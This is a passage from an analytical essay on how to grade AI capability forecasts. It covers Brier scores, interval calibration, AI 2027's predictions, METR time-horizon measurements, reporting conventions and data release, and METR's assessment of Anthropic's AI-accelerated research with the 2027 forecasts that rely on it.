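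The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings had yes-or-no answers, so we can grade the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The median forecasts were 60% for a rise in the cybersecurity rating, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the average score is 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. If the organisers had resolved the persuasion question as "no" instead of voiding it, the average would have been 0.23, which is better than 0.25.

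Participants could also give 80% intervals. If these were well calibrated, about 80% of them should contain the outcome. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and for RE-Bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench, 73% for public opinion and 58% for revenue. The OSWorld figure may use the old outcome of 66.3%, which still appears in Epoch AI's appendix. Each share covers more than 100 people forecasting the same outcome, so one surprising result could fall outside most of their intervals. The survey is therefore closer to seven tests of calibration than to several hundred.

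### AI 2027's figures for 2025

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, included several figures that people could check within months. In August, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%, tdko pointed out that the scenario had predicted 85% by the end of that month. Even the year-end outcome in the AI Digest survey was lower, at 80.9%. This prediction was easy to grade because it had a number, a date and a public benchmark.

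The time-horizon prediction was harder to judge. A graph published with the scenario included a curve that reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, with an interval of 8 to 65 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes on TH1.1, so the curve's 4 hours was still nearly six times the measured value.

One of the forecasters replied that the curve was a simplified version of their original model. They accepted that judging them on it was reasonable, but argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original model's central path to superhuman coding in 2027. They had also found a bug in how the model handled the speed-up from AI research. Fixing it made the model fit past data much better and GPT-5 slightly worse. A grader therefore had at least three versions of the forecast to choose from. The fairest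 choice is the published curve, because readers had seen it before the result came in. A corrected model can predict the future better, but its record should be kept separately from the old model's.

The verdict also depends on what the grader measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared AI 2027 with data on how well models do the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give them. At 80% success, the scenario's time horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as those Naam derived for OpenAI and Google, respectively. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

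These ratios can't be used to grade the original prediction, because it was about a horizon like METR's. They show that such a horizon is a poor guide to the messier work inside these companies, which matters more to many readers. The METR figures in the comparison were also estimated from the models' ECI scores, not measured. Naam discusses the objection that some workplace tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no model could succeed 80% of the time.

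### Agreeing on the rule beforehand

A grader who can choose among several estimates can reach almost any verdict without making an arithmetic mistake. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 60% range, such as Cotra's 15 to 40 hours, one good measurement will fall inside it 60% of the time. With three independent estimates, a friendly grader can find at least one inside the range 94% of the time, and a hostile grader can find at least one outside it 78% of the time. Real estimates usually share data, so the effect is smaller, but the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show that estimates can share data and still be far apart.

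The remedy is to write down how the outcome will be decided before anyone knows it. A rule for Cotra's forecast could have read like this:

> The outcome is the highest 50% horizon that METR has published by 31 March 2027 for a model released to the public by 31 December 2026. Flagged runs count as failures, and estimates that METR does not endorse do not count. If METR changes its tasks, the result is converted using models measured on both suites. If too few models have been measured on both, the forecast is undecided. If METR publishes only a bound, the outcome is treated as a bound and not as an exact value.

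Each sentence settles in advance a choice that would otherwise come up later. The March deadline gives METR time to test models released in December. The third sentence excludes GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody can use its 11.3 hours as evidence against the forecast or its 270 hours as evidence for a faster one. Without that sentence, the rule on flagged runs would have made 11.3 hours an official outcome, although METR doesn't trust it.

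The rule also has to deal with corrections. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 hours two weeks later after fixing the mistake in its curve-fitting. Only the figure on METR's page at the 31 March deadline counts, even if METR later changes it.

No rule will cover every case. AI Digest, for example, could hardly have foreseen that OpenAI would drop a risk category. The organisers can name someone to settle such cases, preferably a person with no stake in the forecast, and allow "undecided" as an answer. If a forecast comes without a rule, as most do, the analyst can still write one before looking up the results. An analyst who already knows the results should grade the forecast under every reasonable rule and call it supported or contradicted only if every rule gives the same grade.

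## Reporting assumptions and releasing data

Someone who sees only the finished chart can't tell which values the analyst filled in. The analyst can show this by giving every value one of five labels and drawing each label differently.

| Label | Meaning | Example | In a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Somebody ran the test and published this value | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours | Filled circle, solid bar for the 95% interval |
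| Derived | The analyst calculated it from published values with a standard formula | The standard error of 2.5 points for a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond | Filled square, solid bar |
| Assumed | It depends on a number that the analyst chose or borrowed | GPT-5.6 Sol's 80% horizon | Hollow circle, dashed bar for the range of assumptions |
| Bound | The true value is above or below this number | At least 16 hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview | Short line with an arrow towards the possible values |
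| Unknown | There is no published value and no good basis for a guess | GPT-3.5's horizon on TH1.1 | The model's name at its release date, with no point |

Two analysts with the same sources should get the same derived value, whereas an assumed value depends on a choice. A result calculated from both measured and assumed values counts as assumed. Otherwise, after a step or two of arithmetic, a doubling time based partly on guesses looks like a measurement.

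Behind each point in the chart is a row in a table, with the source, date, version and assumption. The row for GPT-5.6 Sol could look like this:

| Model and statistic | Value | Label | Source and date | Version | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 80% horizon | 2.3 hours (1.0 to 2.9) | Assumed | METR's 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, June 2026 | TH1.1, flagged runs counted as failures | β of 0.6 per doubling (0.4 to 0.7) |

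The range covers only the uncertainty in the slope, so the row also needs a note about METR's doubts over the 11.3 hours.

Measured values sometimes need notes too. In Epoch AI's tests, the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, although guessing would give 25%. The model often failed to put its answer in the required format, and Epoch AI's scoring gives no points for such answers. The score is accurate under this rule, but it is a poor measure of how much science the model knows.

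The analyst should draw the trend line twice, once through the measured values alone and once with the assumed values included. If the two lines reach the forecast level at about the same date, the reader can see that the assumptions hardly matter.

### Charts that mix conventions

Epoch AI's main plot has error bars of one standard error on each side of a score. METR uses 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data. Either convention works if readers know which one is used.

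Suppose two models score 80% and 86%, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is only 1.7 times its standard error, which is not significant at the 5% level. Epoch AI's error bars extend one standard error each way, so they would run from 77.5% to 82.5% and from 83.5% to 88.5%. A reader who mistook them for 95% intervals would wrongly conclude that the difference is significant.

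If the 95% intervals of two equally precise, independent scores just touch, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 180 tries, compared with about once in six for bars of one standard error. Many readers treat bars that don't overlap as proof of a real difference.

The same mistake can change whether a forecast appears to be wrong. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours. A bar of one standard error would run from about 6 to 23 hours and would just exclude the forecast. Someone who read that bar as a 95% interval would conclude that the model had fallen short of the forecast, but the measurement isn't precise enough to show whether it did.

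An analyst who combines the two sources should convert all error bars to 95% intervals. For Epoch AI's scores, this means multiplying the length of each bar by 1.96. The caption should state that the bars show 95% intervals and which kinds of error they cover.

Warnings also get lost when people copy data. METR prints its notice about measurements above 16 hours on the graph itself. A new chart that copies only the points omits the notice, so the early Mythos Preview looks as well measured as any other model. Shading the region above 16 hours in the new chart would preserve the warning.

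### Why publishers hold data back

Labels help readers see what the analyst assumed, but only the publisher of a score can replace those assumptions with data. Publishers have several reasons not to release that data.

One obstacle to releasing data is that test questions may leak into the data developers use to train models, after which a high score could reflect memory instead of skill. Epoch AI publishes full logs of most of its own runs, but visitors have to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out. For FrontierMath, it shows the logs for only ten public questions. When METR tests open-weight models, it needs a provider that retains no data, because some of its tasks are private. Copyright can also be an obstacle, and is why Epoch AI has not released its logs for MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems.

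These are good reasons to withhold questions and transcripts, but much weaker reasons to withhold outcomes, since a list of passes and failures contains none of that text.

Companies also want to protect commercial secrets, which was the reason Anthropic gave for redacting parts of METR's October assessment. This is a strong reason to withhold information about training methods and unreleased models, because a rival could learn from even a single number that an approach works. But rivals can run a public benchmark on a public model themselves, so this is a weak reason to withhold those results.

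Cost is another obstacle. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a large, up-to-date set of agent runs costs roughly $40,000. The paper's tests of five models on six benchmarks cost about $10,000. These costs explain why evaluators make few runs, but not why they would withhold results they have already paid for. Preparing old results for release takes some work, though much less than producing them.

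Finally, publishers want to keep their announcements simple. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations*, attributes missing error bars to bad convention, laziness and "trying to write for a worldwide audience". He says OpenAI does measure error bars internally. A company that does this could announce a simple headline number and put the standard errors in an appendix. Sanders also warns that readers may misunderstand what an error bar covers, which is a reason to publish the number of questions and runs next to it.

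### Releases that expose less

A publisher can release more than one number without releasing everything. Several smaller releases would answer most questions that come up in checking a forecast.

| Release | Question it answers | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Passes and failures on each run, under anonymous item numbers | Is one model better than another, and how precise is the trend? | Someone may work out which number belongs to which item |
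| Passes and attempts at each level of difficulty | Does success fall as items get harder, and how steeply? | The difficulty levels may be wrong |
| Number of runs and standard error | Could chance explain a missed forecast? | The standard error may leave out some sources of error |
| Number of items that only one of two models passed | Is the gap between the two models real? | The publisher may choose which pairs to report |

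Anonymous item numbers are the most useful of these, because outsiders can calculate the other three from them if the publisher adds a difficulty level for each item. The publisher should shuffle the items once and use the same numbers for every model, so that outsiders can compare models item by item. Related items, such as ten questions about one passage, also need a shared group number so that analysts don't treat them as independent.

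Someone who has run the same benchmark on the same models may be able to match the pattern of passes and failures to particular items. They would then know which items a model failed, and a developer could use this to train on similar material. But they would not learn the text of any item they didn't already have.

Tallies by difficulty reveal less about individual items. LiveCodeBench's results for easy, medium and hard problems were enough for METR to discover that its assumed slope was far too low. A publisher worried about exposing single items can merge difficulty levels that contain only a few.

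Counts of differing items take even less space. The two totals already give the difference between the models, so one extra number per pair is enough. Ten models form 45 pairs, so their counts would fit in a short table. For example, the old and new models that scored 170 and 176 out of 200 might differ on anything from 6 to 54 items. If the publisher reported 14, analysts could work out that the new model alone solved 10 and the old one alone solved 4. Under an exact sign test, two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven 18% of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

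Krsteski and colleagues cite a finding that language models with identical overall accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of items. On a benchmark with 200 items, the standard error of the accuracy gap between two such models would be between 2.8 and 5.7 percentage points. An analyst who has to guess how often the models disagree could therefore get the standard error wrong by a factor of two.

When a test combines many checks, evaluators should also release the number of checks passed. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work, has about 60 checks per task, and a model completes a task only if it passes all of them. If a model had a 95% chance of passing each check independently, it would complete only about 5% of tasks. Forecasters should use the 5% to predict fully correct work, but a forecast of useful drafts may be closer to 95%.

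None of these releases would show whether the items are any good. For that, somebody outside the company has to read them.

### What outsiders can already use

METR publishes its raw data, its analysis code and a plot for each model that shows every task as a point, coloured by how often the model succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to re-estimate the horizons of 26 models, and ErnestScribbler used it to test the human times. Neither analysis could have been done from the published horizons alone. ErnestScribbler has also published the code for that analysis, so others can check it.

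Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, such as success rates by task length, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics and another on how they estimated difficulty.

The largest collection of results for individual tasks is Messier, which Krsteski and colleagues released in July 2026. It has 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks, covering 11,891 tasks and 745 agents, where an agent is a model plus its scaffold. The researchers took the results for 24 benchmarks from public sources, including METR's data, and ran the other six themselves. They converted everything to one format and kept the results of individual checks where they could.

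Messier has results for 192 agents on SWE-bench Verified, but for only five agents on each of ten other benchmarks. HarveyAI-Lab is one of the ten, although it accounts for almost a quarter of all the records. An analyst could use Messier to study a trend in software engineering, but five agents are too few to establish one in legal work.

The researchers also calculated capability scores from these data. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so outsiders can roughly reproduce the index's ranking from open records. Epoch AI's logs of its own runs include individual answers, although Krsteski and colleagues write that it releases only totals for each benchmark. Their description is correct for many scores in the index, which come from other organisations. Epoch AI also keeps its own results and outside results in separate tables, and gives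 a source for each outside score.

Evaluation Cards, a system that Reuel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, flags missing test settings, incomplete documentation, scores from only one party and results that aren't comparable. The researchers based its list of fields on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with people who produce or use evaluations. For the median benchmark, existing documents fill only 10.7% of the fields.

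That percentage measures how much of the list publishers already happen to cover, not how many have adopted it. Reuel and colleagues designed the system to collect information automatically because people had to fill in earlier checklists by hand, and few did. Figures on how many evaluators follow any reporting standard are hard to find. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* noted in March 2025 that developers' system cards still generally lacked uncertainty intervals, months after Anthropic had published advice on adding them.

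### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company that won't publish its data can show them to an outside evaluator instead. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it let METR investigate whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October.

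METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Both 1.1 and 1.4 are outside the interval, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't cover.

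Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR had negotiated the right to say so, and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An analyst can record these as unknown and note that METR has seen them. This is better than no list, because readers can tell which parts of the argument they are taking on trust.

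Releasing the evidence might not have settled the question. METR says that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

Redaction statements are most useful when readers can compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that these companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers can therefore put more weight on the public evidence in that report than on that in the Anthropic assessment.

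Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a correct published bound can still mislead. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of 2. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

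A reader of the public version couldn't have told 1.97 from 1.2. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the previous pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

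Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment, so its independence matters more than usual. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

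### How a 2027 forecast uses the assessment

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather use AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even the group's most aggressive forecaster had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They call METR's report the biggest reason for the change.

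They start from the estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace. They derived this from METR's estimates that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. One way to get the same figure is to apply the 80% on a logarithmic scale, which gives $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74. They then used several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

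| Method | Forecast date | Does it use METR's estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 | Yes |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 | Yes, for the recent pace |
| Extending the speed-up of research per point of capability | July or December 2027 | Partly |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 | No |
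| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | No |

They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson, which points to 2027 if improvements in software alone are enough to keep accelerating progress.

Of the two methods that don't use METR's estimate, one gives the latest date and the other gives one of the next latest. They support a forecast of late 2027 to mid-2028, which is still much earlier than the group's previous view. But they rely on companies' accounts of their own work, and Lifland and colleagues warn that the staff reports may be too optimistic.

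The earliest date, February 2027, is the most sensitive to METR's estimate. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The February date therefore comes from simulated futures that were very unlikely under that forecast. If METR's estimate is too high, the filter has selected the wrong simulated futures.

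An outsider can at least check how much the forecast depends on the single figure of 1.7 by running the filter with several values from a plausible range. With the AI share fixed at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up implies that AI's contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.4. If the total is 2 but AI accounts for only half of it, the contribution is 1.4.

The estimate itself is harder to check because the scores behind the AECI are not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation harder to defend, but outsiders can't test those models.

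Outsiders can check even less of the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that METR's reasons for this claim are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra offers a rough consistency check. To double the overall pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because research also depends on computing power. Cotra estimates that the speedup must be about 10-fold, and Anthropic staff informally report about 12-fold. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because Cotra's estimate is very uncertain and starts from METR's conclusion that the pace of progress has doubled.

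METR found that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more computing power for experiments probably contributed. To test this, an outsider would need to know how much Anthropic's experimental compute has grown. A yearly growth factor would be enough for a first check and would reveal less than the full records.

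Tadepalli also notes that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That forecast also depends on the assumption that an AI able to do AI research would soon master other work, and METR's assessment provides no evidence for this.

Future AECI values will show whether the faster pace lasts. Before the speed-up, the index was rising by about 14 points a year, so 1.9 times that pace would be about 26. After six months, the two paces would put the index only about 6 points apart, and Anthropic's 95% interval for Claude Opus 5 extended 4 to 5 points on each side. After a year, when most of 2027 will be over, the gap would be about 12 points. That should be clear if Anthropic publishes values for both the old and new models from the same version of the index.
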